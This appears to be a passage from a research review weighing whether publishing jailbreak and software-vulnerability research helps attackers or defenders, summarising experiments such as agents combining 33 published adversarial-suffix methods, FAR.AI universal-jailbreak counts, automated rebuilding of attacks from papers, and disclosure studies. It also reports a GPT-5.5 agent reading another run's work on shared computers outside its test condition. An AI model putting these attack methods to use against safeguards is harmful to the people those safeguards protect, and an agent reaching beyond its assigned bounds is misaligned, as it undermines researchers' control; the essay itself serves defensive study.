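The library cut Opus's loss to about an eighteenth, and GPT-5.5's to about a sixth, of what each reached without it. A weak agent with the library could also match a strong one without it. GLM-5.1, the weakest of the four agents that the team tried with all 33 methods, reached a loss of 1.89, slightly better than Opus with one method.

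The results also give some support to the view that attackers would develop stronger attacks even without publication. Ordinary automated tuning improved the best published method's score from 3.78 to 1.70. Opus reached 2.12 using the 2023 method and whatever it could find online, which beat every later method that hadn't been tuned. GPT-5.5 did much worse.

Most of the progress came from merging parts of two or more published methods. The agents then spent most of their attempts adjusting the settings. New ideas were rare and mostly concerned how to restart a stalled search. Opus and another agent, Kimi K2.6, had the best results and arrived at the same central idea independently. That is a small piece of evidence for independent rediscovery, since two attackers who start from the same literature may both find the same next step obvious.

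The ICLR Blogposts essay criticized the many successors to Zou and colleagues' method for improving on it only marginally. The agents combined those marginal improvements into a large one. So a paper that is dull and harmless on its own can be useful to a program that can combine it with thirty others, which makes it harder to judge the risk of papers one at a time.

A better loss matters only if the attacks work, so the team tested the methods that agents built from the full library on two defended models. One was an open model that OpenAI designed as a safety filter. The best published method got 48 per cent of 40 new requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons past it, and the best agent-made method got 80 per cent past. The other was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The injection only had to make the model print one harmless word. The best methods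 from Opus and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time and GPT-5.5's best succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the best tuned published method. The agents had developed those methods on other models, using the random-token task. This is escalation in the sense of a higher success rate against the same defended model, but the agents developed the methods because researchers asked them to.

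The comparison between 33 methods and one uses only the loss on training targets, and other results in the same paper give reason to doubt that this loss predicts success on new ones. In the filter experiment, the published method with a training loss of 0.01 succeeded on 30 per cent of new requests, while the agent-made method with a training loss of 0.13 succeeded on 80 per cent. Overfitting was especially likely in that experiment because the methods had trained on a single request. It also affected the random-token runs, where GPT-5.5's best loss rose from 1.06 on training targets to 2.10 on new ones, and Opus's rose from 0.12 to 0.26. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many more attacks succeeded because of the library.

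The comparison seems to rest on one run in each condition. The agents with the library also started from the strongest existing method, so the result doesn't separate the effect of a better starting point from that of a larger stock of ideas. All the attacks needed access to the target's internal calculations, which outsiders have for open-weight models but not for ChatGPT or Claude. No human attackers took part. The conditions also weren't fully separated, because a GPT-5.5 agent that had only one method noticed an Opus run on the same computers and began to build on its solutions. The researchers then stopped the agent and returned it to an earlier point.

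Most importantly, the experiment compared a curated library with the open internet, not publication with secrecy. All 33 methods were public throughout. Opus found one of them online, and both agents had probably been trained on much of the literature. The library made the methods more convenient to use by putting working code in one place, with a record of what had performed best. An attacker without any of these papers would presumably have done worse than the agents with one method. But the result is stronger evidence about collections and benchmarks than about any single paper.

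The team released its evaluation code and all the attacks the agents discovered, arguing that the results were not a major advance and that secrecy only helps attackers who would find the flaws anyway. But agents that had to find things for themselves found much less in the team's own comparison, which fits poorly with that argument. A better defence of the release is that the code needs internal access to a model, so it can't be used directly on the most capable commercial models.

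### Public techniques in combination

FAR.AI tested commercial models through the same interface that paying customers use. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the search in full in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They assembled 67 techniques from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, with a few of their own, and ran 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations.

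A combination had to pass three rounds in at least one of five domains, such as chemistry or hacking. It had to work on half of 8 harmful requests, then half of 24 new ones, and finally three quarters of the domain's full set of 72. The automatic graders were strict, missing about 24 per cent of the successes that human graders found, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

The most useful comparison for the publication debate is between the combinations that a program picked at random and those that one experienced red-teamer chose.

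| Target | Random combinations that were universal jailbreaks | Expert's combinations that were |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Both selections drew on the same, mostly public, techniques. The expert knew which ones tend to work, and on Grok that knowledge made each attempt about 12 times as likely to succeed. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model. The expert's combinations also tended to succeed on the same models and domains as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93, so the expert exploited existing weak points more effectively but did not reveal new ones.

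Timm and colleagues withheld this knowledge. They replaced the names of techniques with numbers in the relevant charts, showed companies the full version before publication, and offer it on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The table suggests they were right to treat the ranking as more sensitive than the list. But an attacker with a similar toolkit could work out a ranking as Timm and colleagues did, by running random combinations and recording what helped. On Grok, a random search found a universal jailbreak for about $58, so keeping the ranking secret offers very little protection. Secrecy offers more protection on models where random attempts rarely succeed, because an attacker would have to pay for many failures before seeing a pattern.

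It is less clear whether the combinations are stronger than single techniques. The main results compare two kinds of combination with each other, not with single techniques. When Timm and colleagues measured what each technique added, some raised the success rate and others made no difference or lowered it. Publishing a sixty-eighth technique might therefore not help attackers, or it might raise the success rate when combined with the others.

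They also rarely used a public prompt word for word. They expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts in wide circulation, so they took the underlying mechanism from each source and wrote a new version. They call the literature "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". They do not report a test comparing the original prompts with the new versions, so the advantage of rewriting is their professional judgement rather than a measured result.

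The two models that resisted jailbreaking had faced only static attacks, in which the prompts are fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the target's replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used both kinds, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, and counted a success only if at least four of five judging models confirmed it. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and it did jailbreak Claude Fable 5. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites.

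The results are compatible because a jailbreak for one request is much easier to find than a universal one. A misuser with a single question might need only a jailbreak for that question, whereas someone who needs help through a long project would want a method that keeps working. A published prompt can stop working within weeks, but a published procedure for finding prompts may remain useful for years, because each new generation of models can run it better. One such procedure, TAP, dates from December 2023 and was among the methods in the red-team study.

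### From a paper to a working attack in half an hour

The library and the toolkit both contained methods that somebody had already coded. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated the coding. One agent reads a jailbreak paper and writes a plan, another writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan. The system rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, but some were higher and others lower, so the differences almost cancelled out.

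Fang and colleagues wanted an up-to-date test suite for defenders, since engineers who add new attacks by hand may be weeks or months behind. They also acknowledge that the system makes misuse easier. It can shorten the delay that researchers gain by publishing a paper but withholding the code. An attacker might once have needed several weeks of skilled work to read the paper and write the program, but one with a good coding agent may now need only an afternoon.

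The rebuilt program may also work less well than the original. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared agents that had only the paper with agents that also had the official code. The average success rate was 66.5 per cent with the paper alone and 86.3 per cent with the code, compared with 77 per cent reported in the original papers. The code added about 5 percentage points for two of the attacks and 49 for one that had many parts besides its central idea. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly supplied small details missing from the paper and seldom a new mechanism.

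That 20-point difference probably overstates the usual effect of missing code, because they chose some of the five attacks for having shown the largest gains. Their results for the other 25 include a fairer check, since eight of the 30 attacks had no usable official code and the agents had to work from the text. The papers reported an average success rate of 90 per cent for those eight, and the rebuilt versions averaged about 86. Selection may skew this gap too, since attacks without code may be simpler to describe, but a 4-point loss would be unlikely to deter attackers.

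So withholding code gives some protection against complicated attacks but very little against simple ones. The experiment doesn't show what happens when researchers also withhold their prompts, as some do, because "text alone" still included any prompts printed in the papers, and the planning agent copied them directly. A paper that described only the type of technique would have given the agents less to work with, though the experience of Timm and colleagues suggests that a skilled attacker needs little more than the mechanism.

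Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks against the same ten models. The average success rate was about 30 per cent on GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. But one attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, where six others never worked, and a different one reached 82 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B. Someone who tried the attack from one randomly chosen paper would probably have had little success, while someone who could run all 30 would have found a serious weakness in either model without inventing a new attack. A developer, the only person with a legitimate reason to want the full results, would have known from them exactly what to fix.

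### What people managed without a toolkit

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to jailbreak the models of the time. Many succeeded, including people with no special knowledge of language models, and some used approaches that did not appear among the 448 jailbreak prompts the researchers had collected from forums and other websites. If newcomers could invent new jailbreaks in a study session, keeping any one prompt secret would have made little difference.

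The study does not cleanly measure what people can do unaided. Some participants had help from an AI, and the most famous jailbreaks were already public, so a participant who had never read a paper might still have known the general idea. Yu and colleagues also built a program in which an AI repeatedly modified failed prompts, and it made 729 of 766 succeed. This suggests that attackers could already get much of the creativity they needed from software.

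These tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, so we can infer little from the result about the best-defended models of 2026. The experienced red-teamer in the FAR.AI tests had 67 techniques to choose from and still found no universal jailbreak for two of those models. If a researcher does find one for a model like that, other people cannot easily reproduce it. The case for withholding details is therefore weakest for models that newcomers can break on their own and becomes stronger as defences improve, even though writing the attack code has become easier.

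### What a defender can do with one example

The dispute between Cox and Miessler in the previous section was partly about whether a published prompt is more useful to an attacker who varies it or to a defender who trains a filter on it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a similar question in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that a developer had seen very few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers used these to update the defence.

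The researchers tested five ways of using examples of attacks to block similar ones, on three models. The best was to retrain a filter that checks each request before the main model sees it. With one example of each attack strategy, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent. The researchers had also prepared altered versions of each attack, such as the same approach in a different code or fictional frame, to imitate attackers who adjust a method that has stopped working. Retraining cut the success rate of those by 93.6 per cent. The retrained filter refused hardly any more ordinary requests than before in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

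A simpler defence, which looked for telltale character patterns, did nearly as well against close copies but much worse against the altered versions. Cox's claim therefore holds for filters that match wording but fails for at least some filters that learn from examples. Using more imitations helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. This favours the defender, because a developer can generate imitations cheaply and in private.

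But Peng and colleagues designed the altered attacks in advance, and nobody then studied what the new filter blocked to find a way round it. The researchers also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the event. If the developer can, it gets an example whenever an attacker uses a jailbreak, and no researcher has to publish one. Publication helps when the developer's monitoring would miss the attack, or when other companies need the example before anyone attacks them.

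A developer could combine the two kinds of automation by using a system like Jailbreak Foundry to rebuild an attack from a new paper in half an hour, then generating a thousand variations and retraining a filter, possibly all within a day. Fast rebuilding therefore helps the company under attack as well as the attacker. None of these studies tested the whole sequence, though, and a company would want to check that the new filter had not started blocking its customers.

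Defenders have since had some success outside the laboratory. Anthropic began using trained filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a defence with several layers in July. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best models in their tests to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement since then. Some of what the companies learned came from private reports. Davies says his team at the UK AI Security Institute found attacks, reported them and worked with both companies to fix them. It is unknown how much the companies would have learned from those reports without the public literature.

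The FAR.AI results also show that publication achieves little when a company doesn't act on it. The attack techniques were mostly public, and so were the defences that Timm and colleagues recommend, yet the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed by a factor of more than a hundred between the four companies' models. The number of universal jailbreaks that the expert found in biology fell from ten to zero between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. An optimistic reading is that a company can close a specific gap when it tries. Newly published attacks would add little pressure on a company that has not yet dealt with the old ones.

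### The attacks that defenders can use

Researchers usually advertise a new attack by its success rate. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, asked whether defenders learn most from the attacks that succeed most often. They ranked ten kinds of attack by success rate on an undefended model, Llama-3-8B. For each kind, they then built a defence using only examples of that kind and scored how well it protected the model against attacks in general.

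The ranking of attacks by success against the undefended model correlated only weakly with their ranking by how good a defence their examples produced (0.215, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model, but examples of them produced the second-best defence. The most successful attack, which used strings of the kind that Zou and colleagues introduced, had a 62 per cent success rate, but examples of it produced only the seventh-best defence.

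If this holds up, some attacks would give defenders useful examples while offering attackers almost nothing, and a paper could safely report those in full. But ten attacks are too few to establish much. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with a moderately strong relation in either direction. The defences' scores were also close together, with the best at 0.90 and the seventh-best at 0.85, so small changes in the test might change the ranking.

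The defence in this test placed examples in the text that the model reads before the user's request, without retraining the model. Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training elsewhere in the paper, but not to test whether success rates predict usefulness. The finding may not apply to a company that trains its models or filters on thousands of attacks.

The paper's proposed method, A-MESS, chooses attacks as a set, on the theory that a second attack exposing the same weakness adds little. The researchers tried it on another small model, scoring each defence from 0 to 1 on how well it blocked attacks without refusing harmless requests. The model scored 0.20 with no defence.

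| How the defender chose the attacks | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A-MESS | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Highest success rates | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.53 |

With two attacks, choosing by success rate was slightly worse than choosing at random. With four it was much better, so success rates are evidently of some use to a defender. The random score is an average over only five selections, so its lower value with four attacks may be partly chance. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that every additional published attack improves a defence. A defender needs examples of different weaknesses, and one more paper on a weakness that many papers already cover may add nothing.

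The method requires building and testing a defence for many different sets of attacks before choosing one. Developers can do this with private reports as well as papers. The advantage of public attacks is that academics and small companies can use them too, even those who would never see the findings of a large developer's own red team.

### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and then fail when somebody designs one for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of this problem with most tests of defences, though researchers who study image classifiers had learned of it much earlier. *Claudini* cites the paper for breaking a whole set of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with adaptive attacks. Peng and colleagues mention a leading jailbreak defence that people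 publicly broke within hours of its release.

The perfect scores of Opus's and Kimi's methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B are another example, since that model's makers had trained it specifically to resist injections. The agents had developed their methods elsewhere as general search programs, not for this target, and the programs then searched for strings directly against the defended model.

A defender who both trains and tests on published attacks will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit. The 15-fold reduction in the Rapid Response experiment is best read as an upper limit on what the filter would achieve against an attacker who studies it. This risk of overestimating defences also gives researchers a good reason to publish an attack that breaks a well-regarded one. Customers may be relying on the defence and other developers may be about to copy it, so they need to know that it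 failed, though most of them don't need the attack code.

Adaptive tests can also be harder on a defence than real attacks are. Researchers may have the model's weights, plenty of computing power and no risk of the company closing their account. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot usually has none of these advantages. A defence that determined researchers can break may still stop most people who would otherwise have copied a prompt from a forum.

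### Comparing the gains

Both attackers and defenders appear to gain a great deal. The library cut the agents' loss by a factor of 6 to 18, and one example per strategy cut the success of altered attacks by a factor of 15. These gains can't be directly compared because they measure different things. The loss measures how strongly a string pushes a model towards a chosen reply, and a fall from 2.12 to 0.12 could mean many more successful attacks or only a few. The defensive figure is based on successful jailbreaks of three models from 2024, two of them small.

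The experiments also let only one side adapt. In *Claudini*, the agents improved their attacks against models that never changed, while Peng and colleagues updated the filter against attackers who could no longer respond. Both designs favor the side that responds last, but a real company and its attackers keep responding to each other for as long as the product exists. The outcome then depends on how quickly each side responds, and the 28 minutes taken to rebuild an attack measures only the attacker's speed.

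The experiments also don't separate the effect of publishing an attack from that of reporting it privately, which would give the company the same example. None counted the defenders who learn of an attack only because it is public, or the repairs that companies make only under public pressure. Attackers' gains should be measured against what they would have learned without publication, but the agents with one method still had internet access.

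The number of people affected also matters. One improved filter on a hosted model protects against all of that model's misusers at once, so a modest improvement there could outweigh a large gain by a few attackers. But a better attack on an open-weight model may keep working on every copy already downloaded. Where a universal jailbreak costs $58 to find, a published attack that lowers the price to $5 hardly changes who can afford one.

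How much protection a given reduction in success rate provides depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time and a new filter cuts that by a factor of 15, to one attempt in 30. An attacker who can make 30 independent attempts still has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes his account after five attempts, his chance is about 16 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because real attempts are not independent: a filter that catches one version of a prompt will often catch similar versions. But a company that detects repeated attempts quickly will get much more protection from the same filter, and from the same published example, than one that lets people keep trying.

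## Attacks on software before and after a flaw is published

People who run and protect computer networks have recorded attacks for decades, so software has the longest record of what attackers do when a flaw becomes public. Each publicly known flaw has a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. Vendors date their patches, and antivirus firms write signatures, which are patterns that identify an attack on a particular flaw. Researchers can combine these records to count the attacks on a flaw before and after its disclosure. *Large-Scale Vulnerability Analysis* (Frei, May and colleagues, 2006) used more than 80,000 security advisories to work out when people discovered, disclosed, exploited and patched flaws.

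### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Earlier counts of attacks relied on victims, many of whom neither noticed nor reported them. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database. They then searched the honeypots' traffic for attacks on each flaw in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

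On average, secret flaws received 0.55 attacks per computer per day, published flaws 0.45 and patched flaws 0.07. These averages are weak evidence of the effect of publication, because the three groups contain different flaws and many of the patched ones were old. Arora and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of a change in status by comparing how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next, and by running a regression that compares each flaw with itself at other times.

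| Change in a flaw's status | Effect on daily attacks per computer, comparing periods | Effect in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw published without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Published flaw patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Secret flaw published with a patch | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods suggest that publication increases attacks, but their results for patches differ. An arithmetic error may explain part of the difference. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but the paper's calculation appears to treat this as a rise. With the sign reversed, the first method gives an effect of about 0.25 for publication and almost zero for patching a published flaw. The estimates are fragile with or without this change, because only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked.

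A third analysis accounted for how much time had passed. Attacks jumped when a flaw became public without a patch and then declined, which matches an earlier study of three Windows flaws. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks sharply, but they then slowly rose again. The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size, because the model predicts dozens of attacks a day on flaws that averaged less than one.

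Attackers also seem to have learned from patches. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers study the patch to find out what it repairs. They add that attackers would have little reason to attack a patched flaw if users installed patches promptly.

Honeypots record attacks aimed at the internet in general, so they miss those aimed at a specific organisation and probably over-represent crude ones. The researchers also counted attempts, so they could not tell whether more attacks led to more damage.

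### What happens to a secret attack after disclosure

Honeypots rarely catch attacks on flaws that only a few people know about. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for such attacks in old records. The antivirus company Symantec had logged the program files that consenting customers downloaded on 11 million computers, including files that nobody recognised as harmful at the time. When Symantec later identified a file as an attack on a particular flaw, the researchers could check whether anyone had downloaded it before the flaw became public.

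A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws were disclosed. Nobody had previously reported attacks before disclosure for 11 of them. These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and the longest for 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files that exploited them rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that attackers produced all those files by repackaging the original ones. They think it more likely that other criminals took exploits that had already worked and built them into their own malware.

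The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers counted downloads of known malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. The download count included only files that Symantec later saw again, so it missed attackers who altered their files for each victim. The increase could also have a cause other than publication. Security staff are more likely to notice an attack that is spreading, so some flaws may have become public because attacks on them were already increasing.

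The pattern is still hard to reconcile with the claim that attackers know about flaws anyway. Somebody knew about each of these 18 flaws before its disclosure, in most cases months before, but the great majority of attackers apparently did not. The choice between secrecy and disclosure depends on how many attackers know about a flaw, as well as whether any do. Many more people were attacked after publication, but they could protect themselves, whereas the few victims during the long period before it had almost no defence.

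Some attackers also seem to act before a disclosure they expect. Bilge and Dumitras mention the Witty worm of 2004, which appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed. Investigators suspected that its author had held back until a patch was about to arrive. In 2011, the attackers who breached the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before its flaw became public. Buyers of secret exploits sometimes pay in instalments that stop when a patch appears. These cases fit the model of jailbreak hoarding described earlier, in which an attacker uses a method sooner when he expects to lose it. They also show that a cluster of attacks around a disclosure date can include attacks by people who learned nothing from the disclosure.

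### Immediate and delayed publication

Researchers who find a flaw usually choose between publishing it now and publishing it later. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws whose finders first told only the vendor or security firms. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms, according to Mitra and Ransbotham's summary for LSE Business Review.

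Full disclosure made the first attack more likely, spread attacks faster and led to attacks on a larger share of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner. According to Mitra and Ransbotham, defenders also responded faster, so the attacks stopped working and attackers moved on to other flaws.

The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm, depending on how many targets are still exposed when they occur. Suppose each policy leads to 100 attacks, and 80 per cent of targets are exposed in the first month and 20 per cent afterwards. Under full disclosure, 60 attacks come in the first month and 40 come later, so about 56 succeed. Under delayed disclosure, 20 come in the first month and 80 come later, so about 32 succeed. But if full disclosure makes defenders act faster, so that only 40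 per cent of targets are exposed in the first month and 10 per cent afterwards, only 28 of its attacks succeed. Which policy does less harm therefore depends on how much faster defenders act, which can't be determined from alerts alone.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws were published at the same time. They suggest that attackers may choose busy periods because security staff are stretched. Their study compares two routes to publication, so it cannot show what would have happened to flaws that were never published. The people who find flaws also choose the route, and the flaws they publish immediately may differ from the others in ways that affect how often attackers use them.

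Disclosure also leads vendors to patch faster. Using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version of the study also found that vendors patched faster when CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. CERT/CC tells vendors first and publishes later, so a credible deadline may achieve much of the effect of immediate publication.

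The worst time to release working exploit code is probably before a patch exists. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, which analyse how companies deal with flaws, concluded in 2021 that releasing code that early gives attackers a lead over defenders. Unlike an announcement of the flaw alone, the code saves attackers the work of building an exploit while users still have no fix to install.

### More attacks or stronger ones

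These studies provide good evidence that attacks spread after a flaw is published. More people attack the flaw, they start sooner, and they put the same exploits into more malware. None of the studies measured whether the attacks became stronger, for example by testing whether later exploits worked more reliably on the same version of a program or got past defences that had stopped earlier ones.

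The rise in malicious files that Bilge and Dumitras observed comes closest to evidence that attacks grew stronger. But many of the files may carry the same exploit, and a new wrapper that hides it from antivirus software improves it only in a narrow sense. The quick attacks that follow patches aren't evidence of stronger attacks either, because the attackers are learning what the vendor and whoever found the flaw already know.

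Studies that track each flaw separately would also miss much of any escalation. If an attacker gives up on a patched flaw and builds a more difficult exploit for another, the records will contain fewer attacks on the first flaw and more on the second, with nothing to connect them. Researchers would have to follow the same attackers, or at least the same targets, over time to detect such escalation.

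### Attackers who avoid work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied the targets of attacks to explain why attackers were using only about 100 of roughly 50,000 known flaws on a large scale. They argue that building a reliable exploit takes a lot of skilled work, while continuing to use an old one takes almost none. An attacker who wants to infect a great many computers will therefore keep an exploit until replacing it is worth the effort.

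Their model turns this into a waiting time. Let C be the cost of a new exploit, r what each compromised computer earns, and N the number of potential targets. Let Δθ be the extra share of targets that the new exploit would reach. Defenders patch at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. The best time to introduce the new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) × ln[ C/r − N × Δθ × δ/(λ + δ) ],

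or at once if the formula gives no positive time. Suppose the exploit costs as much as 1,000 compromised computers earn and λ equals δ, so that the last fraction is one half. If the exploit would reach 1,000 additional computers, they count as 500, which is less than the cost, and the attacker waits. If it would reach 2,000, or if it cost half as much, he would build it immediately.

Publishing a flaw can lower C, the cost of building an exploit, because a description or a proof of concept saves work. A lower C always shortens the wait before the attacker builds a new exploit. But if the new exploit reaches no additional targets, the attacker builds it at once only when it costs no more than they earn from a single compromised computer. A second flaw in the same version of the same program usually adds no targets, so the model implies that mass attackers will mostly ignore it unless an exploit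 for it is nearly free.

In the formula, faster patching (a higher λ) makes the attacker wait longer to replace an old exploit, because defenders would soon patch the replacement as well. It does so even though it also wears out the old exploit, which seems to give the attacker a reason to replace it. This complicates the argument that blocking an attack provokes a better one. A block is most likely to provoke a better attack when the attacker expects the next method to last, and least likely when the defender has a record of blocking everything quickly.

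Allodi and colleagues tested the model on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. When they paired each attack on a computer with an earlier one, most pairs used the same flaw. The later attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only when the two were about 800 days apart, and even at 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent of pairs still used the same flaw. Pairs that used two different flaws in the same version of a program were generally the rarest. For server software, the results were too close to tell whether these pairs were rarer than attacks on different versions.

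In one apparent exception, attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which under the model they should rarely do. But the publicly available exploits for the two flaws were nearly the same code with different variable names, so the second had taken almost no work to make.

*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it. The rate of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, rather than on the passage of time or knowledge of the flaw. An update moves some users to a version that the old exploit cannot reach. On this account, attackers respond much more to losing targets than to news of a flaw.

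That gives some support to half of the escalation argument, that defenders' actions prompt attackers to find something new. But the new exploit need not be stronger. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers favour flaws that are easy to exploit, so they tend to replace one easy attack with another, and their methods would change over the years without becoming more sophisticated.

Symantec's records identify victims but not attackers, so two attacks on one computer may come from unconnected people. Allodi and colleagues used the victim's country and the number of attacks it received to group similar attackers, which is a rough substitute for identifying them. Their model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks reached. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, although Allodi and colleagues doubt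 this because underground markets have many competing sellers. The model also describes criminals who attack large numbers of strangers, whereas a state agency that wants to enter one particular network may build a new exploit whatever it costs.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often independent rediscovery happens in software, and their answers were far apart.

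*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. It estimated that about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile is found and disclosed by somebody else within a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, largely from web browsers and Android, and estimated that a second party independently finds 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year.

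Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study belonged to skilled specialists, who had chosen flaws worth keeping and had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. Ablon and Bogart could also detect a rediscovery only if it became public, so their figure would leave out flaws that a second group found and kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for flaws reported by more than one person, in products that many researchers were searching at once, often for a reward. Easily found flaws would appear more often in those records.

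Rescorla's inequality depends on the chance that attackers ever find the flaw, which an annual rediscovery rate understates. If the rate stayed at 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of rediscovery over five years would be about 25 per cent. At 17 per cent a year, it would be about 61 per cent. If secret attacks do four times as much damage as public ones, disclosure reduces expected harm when the chance is above 20 per cent, and both five-year estimates exceed that. If public attacks do four times as much damage as secret ones, the threshold is 80 per cent, and both estimates fall below it. The rediscovery rate alone therefore cannot settle whether to publish, even in the field that has measured it best. Some of the people who rediscover a flaw are also not attackers, and the inequality counts only attackers.

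### Faster exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Attackers now often start before a flaw is disclosed or very soon after. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws under attack, reported that about 32 per cent of the flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2025 came under attack on or before the day of disclosure, up from about 24 per cent in 2024. Bilge and Dumitras found that 42 per cent of flaws attacked between 2008 and 2011 came under attack within 30 days of disclosure. The two sources use different data, so their figures can't be compared directly. Attackers who started before publication can't have learned anything from it, so a shorter average interval between publication and attack is partly a sign that more attackers found the flaw first.

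React2Shell is a recent case in which exploit code does seem to have mattered. It was a critical flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites, and it let an outsider run programs on the server. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee, a director at the security company Rapid7, writes that in December 2025 attackers used a public proof of concept and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours.

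McKee still favours publishing such code. He accepts that unskilled attackers run it without understanding it, but argues that capable attackers write their own. If the code is kept secret, he says, defenders face those attackers without being able to test their protections. He adds that security companies can now give a proof of concept to an AI model and get detection rules within seconds.

McKee's own example poses a problem for his argument. Speed matters most in the first hours, when a detection rule still has to reach every company at risk and an attacker needs to find only one company without it. A security vendor could also write the rule from code that the finder shared privately. McKee's argument is strongest where the people who need to test their systems are too numerous or scattered to receive the code privately. He doesn't estimate how many organisations the public code protected,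 or how many attackers would have built an exploit without it. React2Shell is good evidence that copying can be fast, but it doesn't show whether anyone built a stronger attack as a result.

AI reduces the work of turning a published description of a flaw into an attack. The idea is older than language models. Bilge and Dumitras cite research from 2008 on automatically generating exploits from patches. In 2024 Richard Fang and three colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 against 15 flaws that were already public. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when given the official description of each flaw, and 7 per cent without it.

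That comparison is unusually relevant to the publication debate because the same attacker, GPT-4, faced the same flaws with and without the published description. Publication helped it a lot, but GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of 2026, and a better model should be able to find more flaws unaided. The description would then help less, even though the attacker would be more dangerous.

Unlike most researchers in this area, Fang and his colleagues withheld their code. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed 15 AI systems built to attack computers and found that the developers of 10 had released code or other materials. The most common justification was that defenders must prepare. Happe and Cito lean towards openness and compare these systems to general security tools, which people in the industry routinely publish, but they think researchers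 should still report any specific flaw privately first. The comparison is weaker if a general tool can turn each new advisory into an exploit, because the tool then shortens the time defenders have after every later disclosure.

### Whether AI makes embargoes pointless

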